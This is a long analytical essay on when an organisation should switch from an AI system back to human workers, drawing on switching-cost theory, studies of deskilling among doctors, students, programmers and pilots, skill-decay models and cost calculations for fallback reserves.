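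Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that when there are more than two options, each pair must include one that reveals both costs, so a single option that reveals everything isn't enough. Suppose an operator can choose between two AI systems that each show only their own costs and a human team that lets the operator observe both AIs' costs. Regret still grows with T^(2/3). The operator could fix this by running one AI in the background while the other is in charge.

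#### Reading the results of a trial

*Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) shows that the operator can get more information from each switch by giving extra weight to the observations around it. The method compares the average cost just before and just after a switch over windows of one round, two rounds, four rounds and so on, then weights the windows equally. The observations closest to the switch appear in every window, so they count most. This makes regret smaller than T^(2/3) by a logarithmic factor, an improvement that earlier methods based on plain blocks of time can't match.

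Gan's model has no warm-up, whereas new assessors are slowest just after they take over. The office should therefore focus more on the end of the trial. By then the team has settled in, and if the AI can resume at full speed, the team's last weeks and the AI's first weeks make a fairly clean comparison. The office still has to assign errors it finds late to the right period. If it finds a wrong payment from April in October, the error counts against whoever decided the claim in April.

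Trials have biases of their own. Managers may schedule them for a quiet month, when the team has no backlog and looks better than it would during a storm. If the vendor knows the date in advance, it may give the AI extra attention during the comparison. Random start dates reduce both problems. Assessors who know that their jobs depend on the result may also work faster than they could sustain all year.

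### Parallel work on a random sample

Instead of switching back and forth, the office can pay a few people to decide a random sample of claims while the AI handles the rest. Cheng, Zhou and Ji (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Feedback in Online Learning with Switching Costs*, study how much such extra observations help if the operator can make them without switching. Ignoring constants and logarithms, these are their results for two options over 1,000 rounds:

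| Extra observations | Regret |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 100 | 100 |
| 400 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 32 |

The first T^(2/3) or so extra observations barely reduce worst-case regret, because the operator could learn nearly as much from the switches it would make anyway. Beyond that, quadrupling the observations halves the regret. A small sample may therefore reassure managers without improving their decisions.

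In the table, each observation reveals the other option's full cost for one round. The claims office would have to estimate that cost from individual claims. Suppose it handles 10,000 claims a month, so a bad AI costs $6 more per claim than the team. Most claims cost the same either way, but a few differ greatly, and the standard deviation of the difference is $100. If the office samples 1,100 claims a month, the standard error of the average difference is about $3, just small enough to detect a $6 gap. At $8 of assessor pay per claim, the sample costs $8,800 a month, or $528,000 over five years, less than the cost of two full round trips.

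The assessors should decide each sampled claim without seeing the AI's decision, since they might otherwise just agree with it. A senior reviewer can then examine only the claims on which the assessor and the AI disagree, without knowing which decision came from the AI. This misses claims that both got wrong in the same way, which add to the office's total losses but don't change the comparison.

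#### When easy cases go to the AI

Many offices already have people working alongside the AI, and it is tempting to use their ordinary results as the comparison. The trouble is that the AI usually gets the easier claims. Suppose errors cost these amounts per claim:

| | Easy claims | Hard claims | Average for the claims each receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (90% easy) | $3 | $30 | $5.70 |
| Human team (10% easy) | $2 | $20 | $18.20 |

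The team is better at both kinds of claim, yet its average error cost is more than three times the AI's. An office that looked only at the averages would keep the AI when it should consider a fallback.

Random selection avoids this, provided that the office draws the sample before anyone has sorted the claims. The office can still sample hard claims more heavily if it records each claim's probability of selection and weights the results to correct for it. If it selects one hard claim in ten and one easy claim in a hundred, each hard claim in the sample counts as ten and each easy one as a hundred. Claims with no chance of selection are a bigger problem, because no weighting can make up for their absence. A type of claim has no chance of selection if people never see it, for instance because the AI settles it instantly.

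#### What a sample leaves out

A sample is better for measuring individual decisions than for measuring a whole operation. Two experienced assessors with a steady supply of claims have no backlog and need little management, so their cost per claim may be lower than that of ten new recruits after a sudden fallback. They may also be less careful if their decisions don't take effect. The office can let their decisions take effect for some of the sampled claims, which also shows how claimants respond. Even then, it won't learn how people who submit false claims would behave if they knew that humans were checking every claim.

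These biases matter more than random error when the office enters its estimates in the two-way tally. A standard error of $3 per claim comes to $30,000 a month, but random errors partly cancel, so after five months the uncertainty is about $67,000, little more than one bad month. A bias that makes the team look $1 per claim cheaper than it is, however, adds $10,000 to the tally every month. Even if the AI and the team cost the same, that bias alone would trigger a fallback after two and a half years.

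## Measuring how much human skill is lost

Assessors who decide a random sample of claims stay in practice, so the claims office can't use their results to judge people who haven't decided a claim for a year. A human team can weaken in three ways while an AI does its work:

- The people who stay may lose skill because they no longer practise.
- Experienced people may leave.
- The organisation may stop training juniors, so nobody is ready to replace the people who leave.

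When individuals lose skill, the team makes more errors and its running cost rises above $100,000 a month. When people leave, the office has to recruit more staff, which adds to the $240,000 cost of a fallback. A shortage of trained juniors slows recruitment and can affect every employer in an industry at once.

Researchers have measured declines in individual workers' skills in a few occupations. *AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, uses the term "deskilling" only for the loss of skills a person once had. Most of the controlled experiments are about a different problem, failing to learn a skill in the first place.

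The evidence on departures consists mostly of anecdotes, such as Ford's recall of engineers. The available figures on juniors measure hiring rather than skill. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) cites a 13% fall in the hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds at companies that adopted AI, but effects below 1% in Denmark. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why skills are harder to track. Records of AI use at work cover many people but show them using skills they already have, while controlled studies can measure learning but only on a small scale.

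### Two studies of colonoscopy

The best evidence on experienced workers comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. AI systems can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and after the system arrived they used it on some days and not on others. In examinations without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% in the three months before the system arrived to 22.4% in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95%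 confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) found no significant loss of skill in Norway. The study followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations in three phases: before AI, with AI, and after its removal. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
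| Doctors | 19 experienced | 6 experienced, 7 less experienced |
| Examinations without AI | 795 before, 648 after | 1,753 before, 1,521 after |
| AI use during the last measurement | On other days | None |
| What counts as a find | An adenoma of any size | A polyp of at least 5 mm |
| Experienced doctors' rate | 28.4% before, 22.4% after | 28.3% before, 27.2% after |
| Less experienced doctors' rate | n/a | 31.9% before, 36.3% after |

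#### Doubts about the Polish result

The mix of patients changed at about the same time as the AI was introduced. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The study included 795 examinations from before the AI was introduced and 1,382 from after, counting those done with AI. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found a clear fall, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of the patients.

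Even with AI, the doctors' detection rate in the later period was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% they had achieved without it a few months earlier. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, or the doctors may have become less attentive and the AI only partly made up for it. The study doesn't show which explanation is correct.

Most of the fall also came from a few doctors. The five women's rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could easily be chance. Rates also fell furthest at the centres where they started high. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency for an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one.

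*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists further objections: the study has no data on how long the doctors spent looking, and two other measures didn't fall significantly. The second objection is weaker than it sounds, because one of those measures, the average number of adenomas per examination, fell by a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, and only narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas hardly changed, so if the doctors did lose skill, they were probably missing less dangerous growths.

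In a letter with the same title as the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may have shifted their attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. Budzyń and colleagues replied to this and other letters, and called their own work "hypothesis-generating".

#### Doubts about the Norwegian result

The Norwegian study could have missed a real loss. It counted only polyps of at least 5 mm, so it wouldn't have detected a decline in finding smaller ones. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it. They may have paid it little attention, in which case using it would have done little to weaken their skills.

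The less experienced doctors were still learning, and their first-phase and last-phase examinations were about 17 months apart on average, so ordinary improvement could have hidden some deskilling. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues also note that the Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Deskilling might therefore disappear once doctors stop using AI entirely. That would help an operator planning a fallback, but it is a guess from comparing two studies, neither of which measured a loss and then a recovery.

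#### What the two studies support together

A true loss of three percentage points would fit both studies, even though their results appear to conflict. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the detection rate was 28.3% at the start, and the 95% interval for the final rate runs from about 23% to 31%. A lasting loss of six points or more is harder to reconcile with the Norwegian data, at least for larger polyps.

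A third study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), followed a single Japanese centre for three years, with AI in half of its examination rooms. After matching 4,712 patients, it also found no decline in detection without AI. Over three years, though, doctors could have improved for other reasons, offsetting any loss.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) grades the evidence for lost skill as a "signal", meaning it comes from a single study or a design open to confounding. That seems fair. An operator should plan for a loss of a few points among experienced people who still do some of the work, but not assume it will happen.

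All of these doctors kept performing colonoscopies, with or without AI, while the claims office's former assessors may have stopped deciding claims altogether. The assessors could lose much more skill than the doctors did, and the colonoscopy studies can't show how much.

In medicine, a loss of even a few percentage points matters. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* (Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that each additional percentage point in the adenoma detection rate is associated with a 3% lower risk of cancer. If the same relationship holds in reverse, a six-point fall would raise the risk by about a fifth.

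An organisation could lose more skill when its best people leave than when everyone who stays gets slightly worse. The same review reports that detection rates among 136 gastroenterologists ranged from 7.4% to 52.5%. Some of that range must come from differences between patients, but it is far wider than any average loss found after AI use.

### Experiments that take AI help away

Controlled experiments decide at random who gets AI, which avoids the problem of changing patients and makes them better at showing cause and effect. But most last only minutes or hours and involve something new to the participants.

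#### Learning something new

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the trial covered about fifty classrooms and four 90-minute sessions. One group practised with textbooks and notes, another with a standard chatbot, and a third with a version that gave hints instead of answers.

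When the researchers took the AI away, students who had used the standard chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. The version that gave hints largely avoided this harm. Bastani and colleagues attribute the harm to students using the standard chatbot as a "crutch" during practice. These students had learned less of the new material, rather than losing mathematical skills they once had.

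*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a trial from Anthropic's research fellowship, found a similar effect in working programmers. The 52 participants each had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half could ask for help from an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. (Shen and Tamkin report the difference as 17%, although 4.15 is about 15% of 27.) The largest gap was on debugging questions, probably because people without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. Debugging matters for a fallback because somebody who takes over from an AI may first have to find out what it did wrong. The AI group also wasn't significantly faster.

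Quiz scores varied with how people used the assistant. Four participants who left all the coding to it averaged 39%, while seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own approach, so the more curious or able ones may have asked better questions.

For an operator, these two trials matter mainly for training new recruits. If the claims office trains assessors while an AI suggests the answers, they may finish the course unable to do the job without it. The office's budget of $11,000 per person for recruitment and training would then be too low.

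#### Using a skill people already have

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing an existing skill. In two of its three experiments, American adults worked on fraction problems, which most would have learned to solve at school. One group could use an AI assistant that had been given the answers beforehand. After about ten minutes the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone had to solve three more problems alone.

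In the first experiment, people who had used AI solved 57% of the final problems and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with AI could reach three by copying its answers. The AI group may therefore have kept more people who were bad at fractions.

The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone before the AI was available. Among 585 people, the gap shrank to six points, with the AI group solving 71% of the problems and the group without AI solving 77%. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. People who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers solved 65%, while those who said they had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI.

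Liu and colleagues' result is better evidence that people need to warm up than that they forget, because skill can't fade much in ten minutes. The group without AI had just practised on 11 problems, while the AI group had practised less and had perhaps grown used to quick answers. The result gives operators reason to expect a poor first day after a sudden fallback, even from people who know the work.

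Two other experiments from 2026 help explain when the harm occurs. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, people solved logic puzzles alone, then with optional AI help, and then alone again. They used help more when it was cheaper, and those who had asked for it did worse in the final round. *Designing Against Deskilling* found that reducing the use of ready-made answers may help preserve learning. But in the earlier work it reviewed, people whose AI withheld answers avoided a loss but were not shown to do better than people who had never had AI.

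### What pilots keep and what they lose

Aviation has the longest record because airline pilots have worked with automation for decades. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). They switched off the automation in stages until the pilots had to fly by hand and work out their route from basic instruments.

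The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well. They had more trouble with the thinking that flying requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display (Werfelman, 2015, *Use It or Lose It*). Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the aircraft's position is "flat-out intellectual work".

Research from the 1970s found much the same after breaks from flying. Pilots who had learned their motor skills well generally kept them, but their ability to recall procedures, calculate and stay oriented declined significantly within a few months.

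The simulator sessions tested these pilots at only one point in their careers, so they show which skills were weak but not how quickly they had faded. Casner and colleagues suggest that the thinking skills may depend on how closely pilots follow the flight while the automation is on. If so, two pilots with the same number of hours could differ greatly in how ready they are to take over.

Unlike a pilot's job, a claims assessor's job is nearly all thinking. Former assessors might still read an invoice quickly and know how to use the software. They could struggle more with a claim that runs for months, where they have to remember what the claimant has already proved and notice when a new document contradicts it. An operator that tests its staff only on simple claims could easily conclude that they had lost no skill.

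### How fast skill comes back

There is very little evidence on how quickly people regain lost skill. None of these studies measured a loss and then tested the same people repeatedly as they recovered. Liu and colleagues set only three problems after removing the AI, too few to show whether people soon returned to normal. Pedersen and colleagues combined all of a doctor's examinations after the AI's removal into one average, which could hide a bad first week.

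*AI as Teammate* describes the remedy for deskilling, resuming the practice people gave up, as straightforward in principle. That is plausible, and relearning is probably faster than learning from scratch. But the claims office can't estimate from published research how many weeks relearning would take, and its earlier figure of $2,000 per returning assessor for refresher training is a guess.

The office can at least work out what a slow recovery would cost. If ten assessors work at half speed for a month, the office loses five person-months of work, worth $40,000 at $8,000 per person-month. That would use up most of the $50,000 it has allowed for backlog and lower quality, and a second such month would exceed the allowance.

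### Testing a human team without AI

Because little is known in general about how much skill people lose, an operator needs to test its own staff. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals track performance with and without AI separately. The claims office could do the same by giving its former assessors a set of claims to decide without AI and comparing the results with their work from before the office began using it.

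A six-point drop in accuracy would affect the decision to fall back. Suppose the team used to decide 90% of its 10,000 monthly claims correctly, and each wrong decision costs $20. Its errors then cost $20,000 a month. If accuracy drops to 84%, its errors cost $32,000 a month, and the team's running cost rises to $112,000. Falling back from a bad AI would save $48,000 a month instead of $60,000, so a bad spell would have to last more than six months instead of five to justify a round trip.

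#### How many cases the test needs

Let p₁ be the share of correct decisions before and p₂ the share now. The number of cases needed in each period is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

With the figure 7.85, the test has an 80% chance of detecting a real change of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed.

| Change to detect | Cases needed in each period |
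|---|---|
| From 28.4% to 22.4%, as in Poland | 820 |
| From 90% to 84% | 490 |
| From 90% to 87% | 1,770 |

By this formula, the Polish study was slightly too small. With 795 and 648 examinations, it had about a 75% chance of detecting a six-point fall.

The claims office would need about 490 old claims and 490 new ones. At $8 of assessor pay per claim, deciding the new ones would cost about $3,900. A senior reviewer would also have to establish the correct answers, which may cost more than the assessors' work.

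The office can test fewer claims if it takes ones that assessors decided before the AI arrived, hides the original decisions and asks the same people to decide them again. Comparing two decisions on the same claim stops differences between easy and hard claims from adding to the uncertainty. If 8% of the decisions go from right to wrong and 2% go from wrong to right, about 220 claims would be enough. The reduction is smaller if assessors often change their minds about the same claim for no particular reason.

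These numbers are for the whole team. An assessor who decides 100 claims in each period would have to lose about 15 points before the test could reliably detect the loss, so the office shouldn't use a short test to rank its staff. In Norway, three experienced doctors did better after the AI was removed and three did worse, but much of that variation could be chance.

#### Choosing fair cases

The office should select old claims at random. If it uses only claims the team originally got right, the score can only fall, and the test will show a loss even when nobody has become worse. The office should also check whether the rules have changed, because an assessor who correctly applies this year's policy to a claim from two years ago could otherwise appear to have made a mistake.

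An office with no usable record from before the AI can't measure how much skill its people have lost. It can still test how well they work without the AI now, which is what it needs to estimate the cost of falling back today. Repeating the test every six months would show whether that cost is rising.

The office should time the test as well as score it for accuracy, because an assessor who gets every claim right but takes twice as long would still create a backlog.

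#### Keeping AI out of the test

People may use AI even when the instructions forbid it. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In another pilot with stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers switched recruitment platforms and used screen recordings to check compliance.

Similar signs appear in education. FutureEd describes data showing that high school students were spending 31% less time on maths word problems by late 2025 than in early 2023. The researchers think some students were having AI answer the questions within seconds.

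Ordinary work is an even less reliable test. In *When the Scaffold Stays On*, Yao (2026) followed 10,419 users of an online programming site and linked them to contests that ban AI and supervise entrants in person. Yao argues that two programmers can produce equally good work with AI even if one has used it to learn and the other to avoid learning. The supervised contests help tell them apart. A claims office likewise needs to hold its test in a supervised room, on computers without access to AI.

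#### Effort, notice and missing people

A low score can also mean that people didn't try. Liu and colleagues paid participants the same amount whatever they answered, and some skipped problems they might have solved. Staff may try harder if the office explains that it is testing its fallback plan and won't use the results to judge individuals.

If the office announces the test date a month ahead, people may study for it, and the result would show how well they could perform after a planned fallback. A test without notice better indicates what would happen if the AI failed overnight. The office may need both results, since it priced the two kinds of fallback separately.

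The test also leaves out everyone who has gone. The Polish study included only doctors who performed colonoscopies in both periods, which was sensible for measuring individual decline. But if the claims office tests its four remaining assessors and finds no loss, it still knows nothing about the skills of the six people it would have to recruit, who would make up more than half of the team.

Finally, the test itself gives people practice. If ten assessors decide 49 claims each, they may be rusty at the start and much better by the end, and their average accuracy would hide the change. The office should give the claims in random order and compare each person's first 20 decisions with their last 20. If accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, the staff need a short refresher more than a new training course, and the office has its own estimate of how quickly their skill comes back.

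## Keeping a return to human work affordable

If the office repeats its skill test every six months and the scores keep falling, a fallback is becoming more expensive. The break-even rule assumes the price stays at $240,000. When the price rises during a bad spell, waiting costs the office money both because the excess loss builds up and because the fallback itself costs more later.

### Setting a trigger when the price is rising

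Suppose a fallback costs B when a bad spell begins and g more for every month the office waits, while the AI loses x a month. The rule that follows is an original calculation for this case and doesn't come from a published paper. If the office falls back after T months, it pays

xT + B + gT.

A clairvoyant would never leave partway through a spell, because leaving at the start is cheaper. In the office's worst case, the AI recovers just after the office leaves, so the clairvoyant pays the smaller of B and xT.

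- If xT is less than B, the ratio is 1 + g/x + B/(xT), which falls as the office waits longer.
- If xT is more than B, the ratio is 1 + (x + g)T/B, which rises as the office waits longer.

The ratio is lowest when xT = B, so the office should leave once its excess loss equals the price at the start of the spell. Its worst ratio is then 2 + g/x.

It is tempting to compare the loss with today's price instead. The office then waits until xT = B + gT, which takes B/(x − g) months, and its ratio is 2x/(x − g). If g is at least x, the loss never catches up with the price and the office never leaves. The opposite mistake is to count the price rise as part of the loss, which makes the office leave too early. With B = $240,000, x = $60,000 and g = $30,000, the three triggers compare like this:

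| The office leaves when | Months | Office pays at worst | Clairvoyant pays | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss plus price rise reaches $240,000 | 2.7 | $480,000 | $160,000 | 3 |
| Loss reaches the starting price | 4 | $600,000 | $240,000 | 2.5 |
| Loss reaches today's price | 8 | $960,000 | $240,000 | 4 |

A rise of $30,000 a month is steep. With a rise of $5,000 a month, the trigger based on the starting price and the one based on today's price are less than two weeks apart, with ratios of 2.08 and 2.18, so it hardly matters which one is used.

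The price can't rise forever, because once everyone on the old team has gone, the office has to build a new one and further waiting adds little. Suppose the price rises by $60,000 a month but stops at $600,000. An office that uses today's price does eventually leave, after ten months, but it pays $1.2 million, compared with $720,000 for an office that uses the starting price and leaves after four months.

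The office should keep updating B while the AI is doing well and hold it fixed from the first bad month. The formula covers only one spell. If the AI recovers in the third month, the office doesn't pay the higher price, but it will start the next spell with a higher B.

A sudden jump in the price of a fallback can justify leaving earlier. Suppose the former assessors have promised to return if the office calls them within three months of a spell's start, and a fallback costs $480,000 after that. Leaving just before the deadline gives a worst ratio of 2.33, and waiting for the fourth month raises it to 3.

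Drawing the trigger at random lowers the expected ratio here too. For g = $30,000, the office would draw a figure between $0 and $240,000, with figures near the top 1.5 times as likely as figures near the bottom. The office's expected ratio would then be 1.8 instead of 2.5.

#### Published results on changing prices

*Higher-dimensional Golden Section, Generalized Fibonacci Sequence, and Multiple Online Leasing* (2026) recounts that the best fixed trigger has a ratio of 2 when the price is constant and rent accrues continuously. *Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2019) gives a randomised rule for a purchase price that never rises. Its expected ratio is e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, the same as for a constant price, so falling prices don't worsen the guarantee. A skier who waits while prices fall pays less for skis, but when prices rise, only someone who bought on the first day avoids the increase.

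*Optimal online rental decision model with increasing price index* (Xu and Hu, 2013) studies rising prices. *Price Fluctuations* (Bienkowski, 2010) varies the rental price instead, which for the office would be the AI's monthly loss. In *Online leasing problem with price fluctuations and the second-hand transaction* (Feng and Chu, 2020), the price of equipment fluctuates within a known range, and the buyer can resell it after use. The office can't resell a human team, but it might find the assessors other work.

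### How reliance and skill affect each other

A steady rise of g a month is a simplification. People who are losing skill have more reason to hand work to the AI, which leaves them less practice. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model this loop with two quantities: a person's skill θ, from 0 to 1, and the share p of tasks that the person gives to the AI. Writing θₐ for the AI's skill, the rates of change are

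θ′ = θ(1 − θ)[(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

p′ = κp(1 − p)[(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²].

In the equation for skill, (1 − p)(1 − θ) represents learning from tasks the person does alone, and Δpθ represents forgetting, which is faster when Δ is higher. In the equation for reliance, the squared terms measure how badly the person and the AI perform. Reliance grows whenever the AI performs better than the person, at a speed that depends on κ.

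If somebody fixes the share p, skill settles at

(1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp)

wherever it started. The table shows that level for two rates of forgetting.

| Share given to the AI | Skill if Δ = 0.5 | Skill if Δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 80% | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 90% | 0.18 | 0.05 |

When people adjust how much they rely on the AI, there are two stable outcomes, and the starting point determines which one they reach. They either become fully skilled and stop using the AI, or give it all their work and lose all their skill. For a person as skilled as the AI, the boundary between these outcomes is the share of work given to the AI at which the fixed-share formula gives a skill equal to the AI's. With Δ = 2, that share is a third if the AI's skill is 0.5 and 11% if it is 0.8.

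Huang and Vishnoi prove that a better AI never shrinks the set of starting points that end in low skill, and generally enlarges it. For example, a person with a skill of 0.5 who gives the AI 20% of the work ends up fully skilled if the AI's skill is also 0.5, but with no skill if the AI's is 0.8. The decline would be hard to spot early. With κ = 3, which Huang and Vishnoi use in their examples, the person's skill rises at first because they still do most of the work, and begins to fall only when the AI's share reaches about 30%.

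In the model, reliance grows more slowly if people treat each use of the AI as carrying an extra cost. An extra cost of 0.21, on the same scale as the squared terms, makes an AI with a skill of 0.8 only as attractive as one with a skill of 0.5. A claims office could try to get a similar effect by charging each department for its use of the AI.

Both outcomes are extreme. The skilled outcome exists only because anyone in the model who keeps practising eventually overtakes the AI, which is hard to believe when the AI already works better than the best assessor. Letting people learn from the AI's output raises the lowest skill level above zero but doesn't remove the low-skill outcome.

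Huang and Vishnoi haven't fitted the model to data from real people. They show how to estimate its parameters using an invented dataset with four periods of 50 tasks. They also explain what would count against the model, such as finding that early reliance does not affect later skill among people who started out equally skilled.

For an operator, whether reliance is fixed or adaptive matters more than the exact numbers. If a manager fixes the share of claims that people handle, the runaway loop no longer occurs in the model, but the table shows that skill can still settle at a low level.

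### A proposed threshold for AI capability

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, offer more specific predictions. Their model also links skill to delegation, and adds social pressure to use AI when others do. Human capability H changes at the rate

α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD,

where D is the share of work that people delegate, α is the learning rate, β is the forgetting rate and ε is a small constant that lets people relearn from nothing.

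One study simulated 100 people for 200 steps at different levels of AI capability. Average human capability stayed above 0.80 when AI capability was below 0.80. It fell to 0.594 with AI capability at 0.85 and to 0.162 at 0.90. The study places the threshold at about 0.85, where the decline is steepest.

This threshold may depend heavily on how capable people are when the simulation begins. Everyone starts with a capability of about 0.8, and delegation grows faster when the AI is further ahead of them, so people who started at 0.6 would probably reach the tipping point with a weaker AI. Park and colleagues varied five other settings and found thresholds between about 0.82 and 0.92, but they did not vary the starting capability.

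They also simulated practice quotas with the AI at 0.90:

| Work people must do without AI | Final capability |
|---|---|
| No quota | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

Park and colleagues highlight that a 20% quota leaves people with 92% more capability than no quota. But under it people still lose more than 60% of their initial capability, and only the 40% quota gets them above 0.5, the level Park and colleagues treat as resilient.

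#### Testing the calibration

Most of the forgetting rates rest on one figure each. Park and colleagues take a reported decline, assume it happened at a constant rate, and calculate

β = −ln(1 − decline)/time.

A formula with one adjustable number, here β, will always fit one data point, so the fit can't support the model. For endoscopy, the Polish study's 21% relative fall over 12 weeks gives a β of 0.02 a week. But the confidence interval for that fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, which gives a β between about 0.005 and 0.038. If doctors stopped practising for a year, the formula would imply a loss of anywhere from 22% to 86%, a range too wide for an operator to budget with.

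Some of the inputs don't measure a loss of skill. The 17% figure for education comes from comparing students who learned new material with and without a chatbot. For aviation, Park and colleagues treat the 38% of pilots who failed a simulator task as a 38% loss of skill, though many pilots could fail after a slight decline. For navigation, they turn a correlation between GPS use and spatial memory into a 30% decline. They also set the learning rate at 1.0 when estimating forgetting but at 0.05 in their simulation.

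A larger test uses 102 results from 15 countries in PISA, an international school assessment, with internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The model fits these scores well with only three adjustable numbers. However, PISA tests a new group of 15-year-olds each time, so falling scores can't show that anyone forgot something, and internet adoption rose alongside many other changes in schools.

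The warnings about irreversibility are also too strong. Park and colleagues say that a society might need centuries to recover from a decade of delegation, and that getting from zero to half of full capability takes about 2,000 steps. Solving their learning equation with their baseline settings gives about 92 steps. The 2,000 figure does not account for people learning faster once they have recovered some skill. By the same equation, if a team gave all its work to an AI, its capability would fall from 0.8 to 0.159 in about 54 steps and would take about 60 steps of full practice to return to 0.8. A fallback provides that practice, so the office's recovery would be slow and expensive, but the loss would not be permanent.

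Park and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence doesn't establish their threshold. No data from a real team confirms either their model or Huang and Vishnoi's. Huang and Vishnoi's model follows a single learner, so it leaves out turnover. Park and colleagues include turnover in some simulations, replacing 2% of people at each step, but the newcomers normally arrive with the group's average capability, so hiring can't bring in expertise that the group has lost. Neither model includes the help that a skilled colleague can give to a rusty one. In a claims office, who leaves, who joins and who can teach could matter more than gradual forgetting.

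### Quotas, rotation and exit terms

The savings from a practice quota in bad months can offset its cost in good ones. The human team costs $10 per claim, while the AI costs $4 in a good month and $16 in a bad one. If people handle 1,000 of the 10,000 monthly claims, the quota costs $6,000 in a good month and saves $6,000 in a bad one. Over a period with equal numbers of both, the quota adds no net cost, provided people work as efficiently on a small share of the claims as on all of them.

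The office should draw its practice claims at random and include long disputes. Park and colleagues point to US aviation safety alerts that recommend more manual flying when the workload is low. That is a sensible way to keep up hand control, but experienced pilots had more trouble with the thinking than with the controls. An office that fills its quota with simple claims could likewise give its staff too little practice in the harder thinking.

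It also has to decide whether one assessor should practise full-time or ten should each spend a tenth of their time on claims. Under Huang and Vishnoi's fixed-share formula, one full-time assessor ends up with a skill of 1 and the other nine with 0, for an average of 0.1. If all ten rotate, each ends up at 0.18 when Δ = 0.5 but only 0.05 when Δ = 2. Rotation preserves more skill on average when Δ is less than 1, meaning people forget more slowly than they learn.

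The distribution of skill matters as well as the average. One expert can train nine recruits, which ten rusty assessors may be unable to do. That expert might resign, so having two or three part-time experts would be less risky. Rotation also requires other useful work for people to do the rest of the month, such as handling complaints.

The office can check whether its arrangement is working by testing staff without AI. Di Santi and Florida (2026) call these tests "AI-off" assessments in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*. They calculate drift by dividing the change in unaided performance by the time between two tests. A fall from 90% to 87% over six months is a drift of half a percentage point a month. The office would need about 1,770 claims in each test to detect that three-point fall reliably, so it shouldn't change the quota after one slightly worse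 result.

Contract terms protect other parts of the fallback. The office can ask for a short notice period, a usable copy of its claims data and decision history, and the right to keep an earlier version running for a while. Vendors may offer a discount if the office accepts weaker exit terms. Suppose a vendor offers $3,000 a month off the bill in exchange for raising the exit fee from $20,000 to $120,000. The office should refuse if its chance of leaving in a given month is more than 3%, because the expected extra fee would then exceed the discount. Even with good exit terms, the office still needs a reserve, because people will have to decide the claims after it leaves the vendor.

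### When a reserve pays for itself

Suppose the office spends $10,000 a month on a reserve. It keeps one assessor at $8,000 and spends $2,000 on practice days for former staff who have agreed to return in an emergency. The reserve reduces the cost of a fallback by $140,000:

| Item | Without a reserve | With a reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment and training | $110,000 | $40,000 |
| Double running | $60,000 | $20,000 |
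| Backlog and lower quality | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| Contract exit | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Total | $240,000 | $100,000 |

The reserve pays for itself if the chance of needing it in any month is more than 10,000 ÷ 140,000, or about 7%. That is a high threshold, equivalent to one fallback every 14 months on average, or a 59% chance of at least one in a year.

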